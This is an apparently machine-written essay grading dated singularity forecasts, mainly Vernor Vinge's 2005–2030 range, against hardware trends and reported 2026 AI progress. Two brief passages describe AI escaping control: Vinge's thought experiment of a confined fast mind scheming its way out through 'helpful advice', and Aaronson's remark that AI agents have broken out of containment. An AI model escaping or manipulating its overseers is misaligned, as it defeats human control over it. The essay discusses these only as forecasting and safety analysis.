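# Dated singularity forecasts by Vinge, Yudkowsky, de Garis and Goertzel

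## What these forecasts predicted and how to grade them

A singularity forecast is a prediction of when technology will produce an intelligence greater than human. The people who make these forecasts expect change after that point to be too fast and too strange to foresee. Between 1989 and 2010, Vernor Vinge, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hugo de Garis and Ben Goertzel put dates on this event, or on machines they thought would bring it about. As of December 2026, some of those dates have passed and others are still in the future.

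In 1993, Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) forecast that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. He taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, wrote science fiction that won several Hugo Awards, and was the first to popularize the idea of the singularity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer and self-taught AI researcher. He published his dated singularity forecasts between 1996 and 2001, beginning as a teenager, and later disowned them. He was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley by the time of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a book-length argument with the economist Robin Hanson.

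Hugo de Garis (born 1947) is a retired Australian researcher who left theoretical physics for AI and tried to evolve neural networks directly in electronic hardware. From 1989 he wrote about the coming of "artilects", his word for machines far more intelligent than people. He later predicted a war over whether to build them. He planned to finish an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001.

Ben Goertzel (born 1966) is an American AI researcher and entrepreneur, trained as a mathematician, who helped popularise the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). In the years up to 2010 he repeatedly forecast that AGI would arrive within about ten years.

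### The ideas behind the dates

In a 1958 tribute to his colleague John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technology that seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge (1993) quoted the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* but gave "singularity" a narrower meaning. Von Neumann appeared to have faster ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered the creation of a superhuman mind essential. Without it, Vinge thought, the world would have more technology than it could absorb.

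A mind, artificial or enhanced, has superhuman intelligence in this sense if it outperforms the best humans across intellectual work in general. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) required superiority in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Neither a chess computer nor the scientific community meets that standard. The scientific community can do things no individual can but, as Bostrom observed, it cannot hold a conversation in real time. Vinge also distinguished a human-like mind that only runs faster ("weak superhumanity") from one that is qualitatively better. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would arrive at any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life.

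Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work a person can, is a lower bar. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes it as human-comparable cognitive performance. Writers differ over how much human work the machine must cover and how well it must do it, so a date for AGI means little unless we know what the forecaster would have accepted as AGI.

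The usual argument that AGI would lead to superhuman intelligence is the "intelligence explosion" of the British statistician I. J. Good. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea to a paper Good wrote in 1959, but the most quoted version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

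This argument has a gap. A machine that designs better than people do can presumably improve on itself, but each improvement might be harder to find than the last, so the process would slow down instead of accelerating. The argument also gives no date, but in a sentence that Vinge quotes, Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

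Good gave better than even odds that an ultraintelligent machine would be built by the end of 2000. Nothing close to one existed by then, so it is hard to count the forecast as a near miss. But one miss at those odds is weak evidence about his judgement.

### From computing power to a date

Several of the later forecasts get their dates from the same calculation. The forecaster estimates the computing power of the human brain, extends the trend in computer hardware until machines match it, and assumes that the software will follow soon enough that the hardware date can serve as the forecast for thinking machines.

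The trend is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years. Bostrom pointed out that people use the name loosely, applying it to processor speed as well as density, with doubling times from twelve months to two years. He preferred to state the law as growth in the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. The doubling time matters because, over ten years, computing power grows about a thousandfold if it doubles every twelve months but only 32-fold if it doubles every two years.

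The most influential estimate of the brain's computing power came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He started from the retina, the best understood large circuit in the nervous system, which detects edges and motion before passing the image on. Computer vision software did much the same job, so he estimated how fast a computer would have to run it to keep up with the retina. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) put that speed at a billion calculations per second and scaled it up by the number of neurons to get ten trillion for the whole brain. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and the figure rose to a hundred trillion, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004).

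Bostrom also made a cruder estimate. He multiplied a hundred billion neurons by five thousand synapses per neuron, a hundred signals per second per synapse and five bits per signal. The result was roughly 10^17 operations per second, a thousand times Moravec's higher figure. Bostrom regarded it as close to an upper bound, since the brain seems to contain a lot of redundancy.

Turning any of these numbers into a date takes one line of arithmetic:

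years until parity = doubling time × log₂(brain's power ÷ today's best machine)

In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer ran at 1.5 trillion operations per second. Moravec's estimate for the brain, a hundred trillion, was about 67 times more, or six doublings, and Bostrom predicted that hardware would match it between 2004 and 2008. With the upper bound of 10^17 he got 2015 to 2024. This thousandfold increase in the estimate moved the date by less than twenty years. If power doubles every eighteen months, a tenfold error shifts the date by only five years. Much of the method's appeal is that a forecaster can be badly wrong about the brain and still name roughly the right decade for the hardware.

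Specialists in the early 1990s disagreed by much more than a factor of ten about how far computer hardware was from matching the brain. In August 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. According to Vinge, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware parity was ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, so that the machines might be short by a factor of ten billion. At eighteen months per doubling, those two minority views put parity about fifteen and about fifty years away.

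The hardware arrived near the early end of Moravec's range. Moravec counted several supercomputers above ten trillion operations per second by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech passed that mark by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars. In an October 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 260 trillion, well above Moravec's higher figure too. He added that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred.

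The remaining assumption, about software, is the weakest part of the calculation, though there was a respectable case for it. Moravec observed that the computers available to AI researchers had been stuck at about a million instructions per second for decades, so the field's failures in those years were no evidence of what faster machines could do. When those computers became more powerful in the 1990s, robots started to do things that had been out of reach, such as driving long distances. He could also fairly say that the record-setting supercomputers of the early 2000s were not available for robotics. His own later forecast was about $1,000 personal computers, which he expected to match the brain by about 2030.

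Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed. He thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. If he was even partly right, we can learn very little from a hardware curve about when thinking machines will come, because nobody has a similar curve for predicting breakthroughs.

Direct forecasts of when the software would arrive had little support. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) compared technology with the evolution of nervous systems. His sequence ran from electronic switching by 1920 to computers by 1950 and semi-intelligent machines by 1980, and by analogy he expected truly smart machines by 2010. Bostrom allowed about fifteen years for neuroscience to learn enough about how the brain works, and called the figure a wild guess. Yudkowsky also came to reject inferring dates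 from hardware.

### Four questions for a dated forecast

Armstrong and colleagues count any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction. They advise graders to first extract the falsifiable part, without making it stronger or weaker than its author meant it. For a dated forecast, this mostly means identifying the event the writer predicted, the date or range of dates, the writer's confidence, and any conditions on the prediction.

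It is easy to forget to check which event a forecast was about. Moravec's "ten to forty years" was an estimate for hardware, and it did well as one. Someone who remembers it as an estimate for thinking machines will grade it quite differently, and readers of his 1988 book *Mind Children* still argue over which of the two he was dating there. AGI and the singularity also need to be distinguished, since a machine could match people at all their work without setting off anything like Good's intelligence explosion.

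A missed forecast should count more against a writer who was certain than against one who, like Good, thought the event somewhat more likely than not.

Conditions are the part of a forecast most open to abuse. Almost every forecast has unstated ones, such as that no world war intervenes. Armstrong and colleagues recommend stating these assumptions, and note that doing so makes a prediction less bold and more likely to be true. This is useful while a forecast is still open, but adding conditions after it has failed makes the failure easy to excuse, so the fair rule is to hold writers to the conditions they stated at the time.

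Dates come in several forms. A point date names a single year, and a range names the earliest and latest years the forecaster expects. A target date is a deadline someone sets for building something, which can differ from when they expect it to exist. A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met, such as enough funding. A relative date, such as "in ten years", counts from when the forecast was made.

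Suppose an engineer predicted in 2000 that a robot would run a restaurant kitchen without human help, and the first such kitchen opened in 2019. The grade for this prediction depends on how the engineer worded it.

| Form of the date | What the engineer wrote in 2000 | Verdict after 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Point date | "It will happen in 2015." | Wrong by four years |
| Range | "It will happen between 2010 and 2025." | Right |
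| Target date | "My company aims to open one in 2015." | If the company had none by then, it missed its target; the engineer's actual expectation is unknown |
| Conditional forecast | "It will happen by 2015 if investors put up $100 million." | Wrong if they did, untested if they did not |
| Relative date | "It will happen within fifteen years." | Wrong |

The other questions can still change these verdicts. If a kitchen that reheated frozen meals had opened in 2012, the verdict on "within fifteen years" would depend on whether the engineer would have counted it. So would the verdict on the conditional forecast, provided investors had put up the money. If the engineer had given the 2015 date a 60 percent chance, the miss would be unremarkable. The range succeeded partly because it was wide, and a forecast that covers sixteen years deserves less credit for a hit than one that covers three.

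Relative dates move forward each time someone repeats them. If the engineer had written "within fifteen years" again in 2005, the new deadline would have been 2020 and the forecast would have come true. A grader therefore has to convert each statement into a calendar year and count each one separately, including the misses. Some relative dates can't be converted. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, expected an ultraintelligent machine "within a few decades", which doesn't give a specific deadline. Vinge called the problem with relative dates "relative-time ambiguity" and avoided it by naming the years.

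## Vinge's 1993 forecast of superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, then wrote a 900-word opinion piece about it for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, an American magazine of science and science fiction. He predicted that people would "soon" create intelligences greater than their own and that the world would then pass far beyond human understanding, but he gave no year. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction includes this central passage in its *Singularity* entry.

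He came closest to giving a deadline in a remark about science fiction. He wrote that anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the story's world intelligible. This implies that he expected the singularity within about a hundred years and already thought a nuclear war could stop it.

Vinge later recalled that almost all his science fiction had dealt with the idea. His own list, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, includes no non-fiction on the singularity in the ten years between the *Omni* piece, which he called his "first in-print fling" at the subject, and the March 1993 paper in which he gave dates.

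He wrote that paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center held in Ohio for engineers to discuss speculative ideas about the far future. Moravec was also an invited speaker. The proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), contain both men's papers and a transcript of their panel discussion.

### Two dated claims in one paper

In his abstract, Vinge wrote that within thirty years "we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and that the human era would end shortly after. Thirty years from the symposium is March 2023. The first prediction is strictly about means, so it would be true if people could have built a superhuman mind by then but nobody had. This makes it very hard to check.

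In the body of the paper, Vinge wrote that he believed the creation of greater-than-human intelligence itself would occur within the same thirty years. But Charles Platt had pointed out to him privately that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

The range ends in 2030, seven years later than the thirty-year claim. It starts in 2005, so Vinge also thought superhuman intelligence was unlikely to arrive in the 1990s. He wrote that he would be "surprised" by a date outside the range, which expresses confidence, but he never gave a probability.

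Within this range, Vinge probably had the 2010s in mind, with 2030 as an outer limit. He wrote that he would be more comfortable looking at the events he forecast from a distance of a thousand years "instead of twenty", which would put them around 2013. He also described the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s as the decades in which the world would slide toward the edge.

Vinge's forecast should be judged by its range of 2005 to 2030, because he wrote the range specifically to remove an ambiguity. A slightly revised version of the paper, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), has no abstract but keeps the range. The thirty-year line is more quotable, and some readers start from it. *Deep Dive* (2023), a LessWrong forum post, counted forward from 1993 and concluded that Vinge had predicted the event for around 2023 before turning to the range.

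### How Vinge argued for the range

Vinge saw four ways technology could produce a superhuman intelligence. Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. People might become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhuman. Finally, biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

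Vinge was more confident because there were four paths, and success on any one would be enough. If each had an independent 40 percent chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 87 percent. But the paths are not independent, since Vinge noted that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and ten years later he added that the fourth, biology, does too, indirectly. If hardware stopped improving, all four could stall together.

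Vinge thought "intelligence amplification", his name for connecting people and computers more closely, was very likely a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because the hardest problems of building a mind have already been solved in humans. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test, and he suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. He also considered direct links to the brain. A link carrying a hundred bits per second would greatly help some stroke patients, and one into the optic nerve might carry a million, if surgeons could place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. He thought the internet was advancing fastest of all the projects he listed and might bring on the singularity before anything else.

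Under the terms of Vinge's forecast, an enhanced human or a network of people and machines would count as well as an AI. This matters for grading, because people now tend to remember the forecast as one about AI.

Computer hardware had improved along a steady curve for decades, and Vinge based his thirty-year estimate "largely on this trend". He expected the software to be tricky to devise, with many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

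This warning partly conflicts with his range of 2005 to 2030. Most of the specialists whose views he reported expected hardware to match the brain between 2002 and 2032. If hardware had to go well past that point before machines could think, the later estimates would put thinking machines after 2030. Vinge did not explain how he got his range from these estimates. It makes sense if he expected hardware to match the brain fairly early, or if he thought that networks or enhanced humans might reach superhuman intelligence before AI.

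Vinge expected the consequences to follow quickly. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection. Humans can imagine the results of an action without taking it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A superhuman mind could run such simulations much faster still, and Vinge thought the resulting change would be as great as the one from animals to humans. Such a mind could also set off Good's intelligence explosion.

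Finally, Vinge argued that no one could prevent this: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He reasoned that every advance in automation gives an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids one only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He therefore could not have blamed regulation if the Singularity had failed to arrive on time.

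### Which kind of superhuman mind

Whether the forecast comes true also depends on how superhuman the mind has to be. Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity (a faster mind) from strong superhumanity (a better one) while arguing that people could not keep such a machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their house by masters who thought a million times more slowly, so that each second for the masters gave the prisoner eleven and a half days to think. Vinge had little doubt that over a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would lead to an escape.

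Vinge thought even weak superhumanity would be enough to end human control. But he believed that most speculation about superintelligence relied too much on the weak kind, and that the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind. Strongly superhuman minds would probably communicate far faster than speech allows. They might copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to fit the problem. He called these abilities essential features of both strong superhumanity and the singularity.

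The speakers on the 1993 panel also discussed whether faster means smarter. Moravec thought it did, because a machine like us but faster could handle bigger problems in the time available and would out-compete us in almost any situation. The moderator, Geoffrey Landis, wasn't convinced that intelligence was only a matter of speed. He said Einstein's discovery of relativity would still have been impressive if it had taken fifty years.

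Vinge never specified which kind of superhumanity "this event" required. He called weak superhumanity a form of superintelligence, so the wording of the forecast seems to allow it. On that reading, a machine that can think as well as a capable person would be enough, given hardware to run it much faster. Vinge (2010) gave a more demanding definition in notes for a talk to AI researchers, describing the singularity as the arrival of creatures "who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". A machine that was superb only at mathematics and programming would not meet this definition.

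The strong reading makes the forecast harder to fulfil and to grade. To show that a machine is strongly superhuman, we would need evidence that people could not have reached the same results by thinking for longer, and it isn't obvious what that evidence would be.

### Restatements from 2003 to 2019

In 2003, Vinge went back over the paper and added comments, which appear in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013). Beside the range he wrote that he still found it reasonable. He also admitted that the paper had missed what he now considered the strongest argument against a singularity. People might build hardware that is powerful enough and still be unable to organize it into a superhuman mind. He expressed this as a half-joking counterpart to Moore's law:

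maximum software effectiveness ∝ log(hardware effectiveness)

Under this rule, each doubling of hardware power adds only a fixed amount to what the software can do. If we measure hardware against an early computer, a machine a million times as powerful would be only twice as effective as one a thousand times as powerful, since the logarithm of a million is twice that of a thousand. Exponential growth in hardware would then give only linear growth in ability, and a date based on the hardware curve would be far too early. Vinge took the objection seriously but did not change his dates.

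The 2003 comments also distinguish a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", in which it takes decades, perhaps more than a century. The forecast concerns the creation of a superhuman intelligence, so in principle the length of the transition afterwards shouldn't matter. But in a talk two years later, Vinge said people might disagree about when a soft takeoff began and ended, so a grader might have no single event to look for before the end of 2030.

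Vinge gave two relevant talks in 2005, the first year of his range, and was more cautious in both. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he advised his audience not to buy "a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated", and to plan for several scenarios instead, though he had based his own forecast largely on a trend. He offered four scenarios: the collapse of computing, a long stagnation with ever-older software, the singularity, and law enforcement through computers everywhere. He thought the singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic scenario. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he repeated this view but added that the singularity was "not at all a sure thing". Two years later he gave a talk on what might happen if there were no singularity.

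In 2008 he returned to the date in "Signs of the Singularity", an essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. According to Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he now had five paths to superhuman intelligence and thought that any of them could succeed by 2030. The new one was "Digital Gaia", in which a network of tiny processors embedded in everyday objects would become effective enough to count as a superhuman being. He also leaned toward a hard takeoff, imagining a research group that tries variations of a theory until one experiment works and the result transforms the world within hours.

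In October 2009, Vinge first attached an explicit exception to his dates. In *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (McCauley, 2009), the interviewer quoted the thirty-year forecast from the abstract and asked whether the world was still on track about halfway through. Vinge referred instead to the range of 2005 to 2030 and said he thought it was, barring catastrophes such as nuclear war. He said that pure AI had been "in eclipse", but he thought the supercomputers of the 2010s might produce some interesting surprises.

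Vinge gave the same range and exception in his 2010 talk. By then, supercomputers had passed a thousand trillion operations per second, and he judged that hardware was still on Moravec's schedule.

In *A Chat with Vernor Vinge* (Ottinger, 2011), the interviewer asked Vinge whether he still expected the singularity "within 20-30 years". A yes would have moved the deadline to between 2031 and 2041. Vinge replied that, barring catastrophes such as world nuclear war, he would be surprised if it hadn't happened by 2030. *The Singularity and Schools* (Danaylov, 2012) reported another interview, in which Vinge said he still held his 1993 position.

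Vinge worded his forecast most carefully in April 2018, when he told the consulting firm Roland Berger's magazine that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence had not arrived by 2030, "if such a development is possible" (*Should we fear AI and singularity?*, 2018). He added that only a catastrophe that ended civilization could prevent or postpone it. He discussed the singularity again in 2019 in one of his last podcast interviews, but the episode description in Metacast's *VALE* mentions no dates. Vinge died on March 21, 2024, almost seven years before the end of his forecast range.

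Vinge kept 2030 as his upper limit from 1993 to 2018, even as the date went from 37 years away to less than 13. A forecaster who starts with a wide range should not change his mind much when half of it passes without the event. Suppose that by "surprised" Vinge meant a 5 percent chance of the event coming before 2005 and a 5 percent chance of it coming after 2030 or never, and that he spread the other 90 percent evenly over the years between. In 1993 he would have given a 95 percent chance that it would happen by the end of 2030. In April 2018, knowing only that it had not happened yet, he should still have given about 90 percent.

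### Whether the conditions weaken the forecast

Vinge used three kinds of qualification over the years, and they have different effects.

The exception for catastrophes is the easiest to accept. The dated sentence of 1993 doesn't contain it, and Vinge's own word for adding it was "amend", so under a strict rule it came too late. But his 1983 *Omni* piece already made an exception for nuclear war, and hardly anyone who predicts a new technology means that it will arrive even if civilization collapses first. The exception is also narrow, at least in the 2018 version, since a recession or a slump in AI funding would not qualify. And it would be easy to tell whether a large enough catastrophe had happened, so nobody could use the exception to excuse an ordinary miss.

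Calling the singularity the "most likely non-catastrophic outcome" is a much weaker claim than saying one would be surprised if it had not happened by 2030. Someone who gave catastrophe a 40 percent chance, the singularity 35 percent and stagnation 25 percent could honestly use the phrase while expecting that there would probably be no singularity. In 2010 Vinge used the phrase and repeated the 1993 dates in the same sentence, as if the two went together. A year later he returned to saying he would be "surprised". It is hard to tell from this whether his confidence really dropped in the mid-2000s or he was just being careful in front of technical audiences.

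The phrase "if such a development is possible" could weaken the forecast the most. If we take it as a formal condition, the forecast is right if superhuman intelligence arrives by the end of 2030, wrong if it arrives later, and doesn't apply if it is impossible. But if it hasn't arrived by January 2031, nobody will be able to tell whether it is late or impossible, so nobody could mark the forecast wrong at its deadline.

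Vinge already had this doubt in 1993, when he wrote that maybe the singularity "won't happen at all" and cited the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, who had both argued against the possibility of thinking machines. But he discussed it separately, after giving his dates. A forecaster who says he will be surprised if something hasn't happened by 2030 has already allowed for the chance that it can't happen. On this reading, the 2018 wording states a doubt that "surprised" already covered, and it doesn't protect him any further. If 2030 ends without a superhuman intelligence, and without a catastrophe large enough to explain its absence, his 1993 forecast was wrong.

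## How Vinge's forecast stands in December 2026

Vinge's lower bound held, since nobody had created a superhuman intelligence by the end of 2004 and nothing then came close. He deserves a little credit for this, because Good had given better than even odds of an ultraintelligent machine by the end of 2000. But anyone who doubted in 1993 that thinking machines were near would also have been right about those years.

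### The thirty-year claim

Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in March 2023. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online archive of predictions, lists this one as incorrect because neither superhuman intelligence nor the end of the human era had come by then.

That verdict is right for the sentence in the body of the paper, where Vinge predicted the creation itself. OpenAI released its model GPT-4 in the same month. Jack Clark, in *Automating AI Research* (2026), quotes measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, of the longest tasks a model can finish in half of its attempts. For GPT-4, these were tasks that take a skilled person about four minutes. By early 2026, the best model could finish tasks that take a skilled person about twelve hours.

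Vinge's abstract is easier to defend because it mentions only the "technological means". If an AI built by 2030 turns out to be superhuman, its makers may have relied mostly on methods that were public by March 2023. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argues that the field advances mainly by enlarging a system that works, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Fundamental new ideas, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, come along only occasionally. If he is right, the builders of 2023 already had the methods they needed and lacked only more chips and several years of engineering.

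But more chips and several years of engineering are a large part of the means. At least one important idea also came after the deadline. OpenAI's o1 model of 2024 depended on a decision to scale up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward. *State of play of AI progress*, a sceptical 2025 essay, treats that decision as different in kind from routine improvement. And if "means" includes whatever people could have worked out with a few more years and better hardware, they arguably had the means in 1993. The thirty-year claim therefore failed in both versions, though it may turn out to have missed by only a few years.

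### Vinge's signs that the singularity was near

Vinge also told readers to watch for automation taking over higher and higher-level jobs as the singularity approached. Software for algebra and engineering design had already freed people from most low-level drudgery. He expected an ever smaller elite to do the truly productive work, until the old predictions of technological unemployment finally came true.

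AI research is a good place to check the first part of this, because the work is highly skilled and automating it is the first step in Good's intelligence explosion. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team concluded the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

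The estimate is rough enough that the team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The team's main measure was an index that combines many benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Other ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check the rest of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

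If the figure of two is right, AI must be helping individual researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through larger training runs as well as better methods, so if training runs grow no faster than before, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so:

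labour speed-up = (speed-up in methods)² = 2² to 3² = 4 to 9

Researchers also make the easiest improvements first, so sustaining the faster pace takes more and more labour. Allowing for this, Cotra put the current speed-up at perhaps ten, but stressed that it could be much higher or lower. Anthropic staff estimated about twelve in informal polls.

This is the automation of high-level work that Vinge described, but people still direct it. The evaluators found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers reported "signs of life" there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

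Vinge's prediction of technological unemployment has less support. In May 2026 Clark still wrote about an economy with much capital and few workers as something to expect. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the speed-up, so a company that was automating much of its own work was still adding people. Hiring at one fast-growing company doesn't show what is happening to jobs in general. A rise in national unemployment would confirm the prediction only if economists could separate the effect of AI from that of an ordinary downturn.

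Vinge's other sign was that ideas would spread ever faster and that even the most radical would quickly become commonplace. The idea of the singularity is itself an example. In a 2009 debate with Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that superhuman AI might be a thousand or several thousand years away. In September 2026 he wrote that the singularity had begun, though very unevenly. Huxiu's *奇迹与恐惧的年代* (2026), a Chinese essay, recounts his change of mind. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said on a podcast in July that we are "in the singularity".

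Understanding has not kept up with new results. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, ran to 166 pages, and nobody had fully understood it by the time Huxiu's essay appeared. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described something similar as "Edelson's Law", under which the number of important insights that nobody is making grows exponentially. He blamed technological progress that was too fast for human minds, and thought people might begin to catch up if it slowed.

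### Vinge's signs that it would never come

In 1993 Vinge also tried to imagine what people would see if the singularity were not going to happen. If single neurons did far more computing than most specialists believed, or if Penrose or Searle was right about thinking machines, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed for further improvements. They would have very powerful hardware, but nothing on it ever "woke up". This period would probably look like a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress.

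The hardware didn't level off on that schedule, since supercomputers became roughly a hundred times faster between the early 2000s and 2010.

In his 2005 talk to software engineers, Vinge based three of his four scenarios on what can happen to an exponential curve. In one, it keeps rising for long enough to produce the singularity. In "The Machines Stop", it collapses because something such as an electromagnetic pulse attack destroys the semiconductor chips that nearly everything depends on. Vinge suggested encouraging hobbyists who build things without semiconductors, since they might save civilization. In "Legacy Software Forever", the curve flattens, either because hardware designers run out of ideas or because programmers can't manage complexity above some limit. Software grows more bloated for less benefit, enormous projects fail, and programmers have to choose between searching old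 code for what they need and writing it again. The fourth scenario, "Ubiquitous Law Enforcement", requires only a few more years of hardware improvements.

In a talk two years later, he developed the flattening curve into a scenario, the "Age of Failed Dreams". It begins when software projects meant to exploit more powerful hardware fail too badly for any amount of money to disguise. Long Now's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), a summary of the talk, mentions earlier failures at the FBI, the US tax authority and in air traffic control. Buyers then lose interest in faster chips that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails without reaching any physical limit. Materials research stagnates for lack of new computers, and few people are surprised when strong AI never arrives. Vinge pictured nerds in old people's homes in 2040, still asking where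 the singularity was.

Vinge sketched three long-term futures for such a world. In one, nations return to a nuclear standoff that ends in a "bad afternoon" of war. In another, a smaller, better educated population enjoys a long golden age. He found the third, a cycle of disasters and recoveries, much more plausible than the golden age.

The Age of Failed Dreams has not begun. That scenario requires demand for computing to fall, but Clark describes demand for AI that exceeds the supply of computing power, and hundreds of billions of dollars going to organisations that aim to automate AI research. Large software projects can still fail, but programmers found another way to use the hardware, one that Vinge had pointed to. In 2003 he said the two most important trends to watch were progress with large software projects and progress in applying biological models to large parallel systems. In 2005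 he listed neural networks among those models, thought that hardware might at last be good enough for them, and described programming as an exercise in "training/teaching". Today's language models are neural networks, and developers train them instead of writing out their abilities line by line.

Vinge's half-joking rule about software, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", implies that if hardware keeps improving at the same exponential rate, the effectiveness of the best possible software rises by only a fixed amount each year. METR found Anthropic's models gaining nearly twice as much per year on a benchmark index as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. This counts against the rule but doesn't refute it, because the index may not measure what Vinge meant by effectiveness, and software far below its limit could speed up for a while before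 reaching it.

### Whether superhuman intelligence has already arrived

The best evidence that it has comes from mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a well-known geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released 706 significant results at once in October. On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts these events. Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checkers. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof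 might come in 2050.

Yudkowsky called this result the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI, so it is a warning sign and not necessarily the event itself. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years earlier even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that reasons to panic included AI agents breaking out of containment and AIs solving the Millennium Problems, famous mathematical problems that include Riemann and Navier–Stokes. Now that both have happened, he objects to critics who keep choosing a new test.

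The economics writer Noah Smith goes further in *Superintelligence is already here, today*. He argues that AI now handles language, concepts and patterns well enough, and can combine this with what computers have long done far better than people. This comes close to what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a mind like ours that runs much faster. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes to the question in their title, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* If they are right, speed alone might satisfy Vinge's weaker definition.

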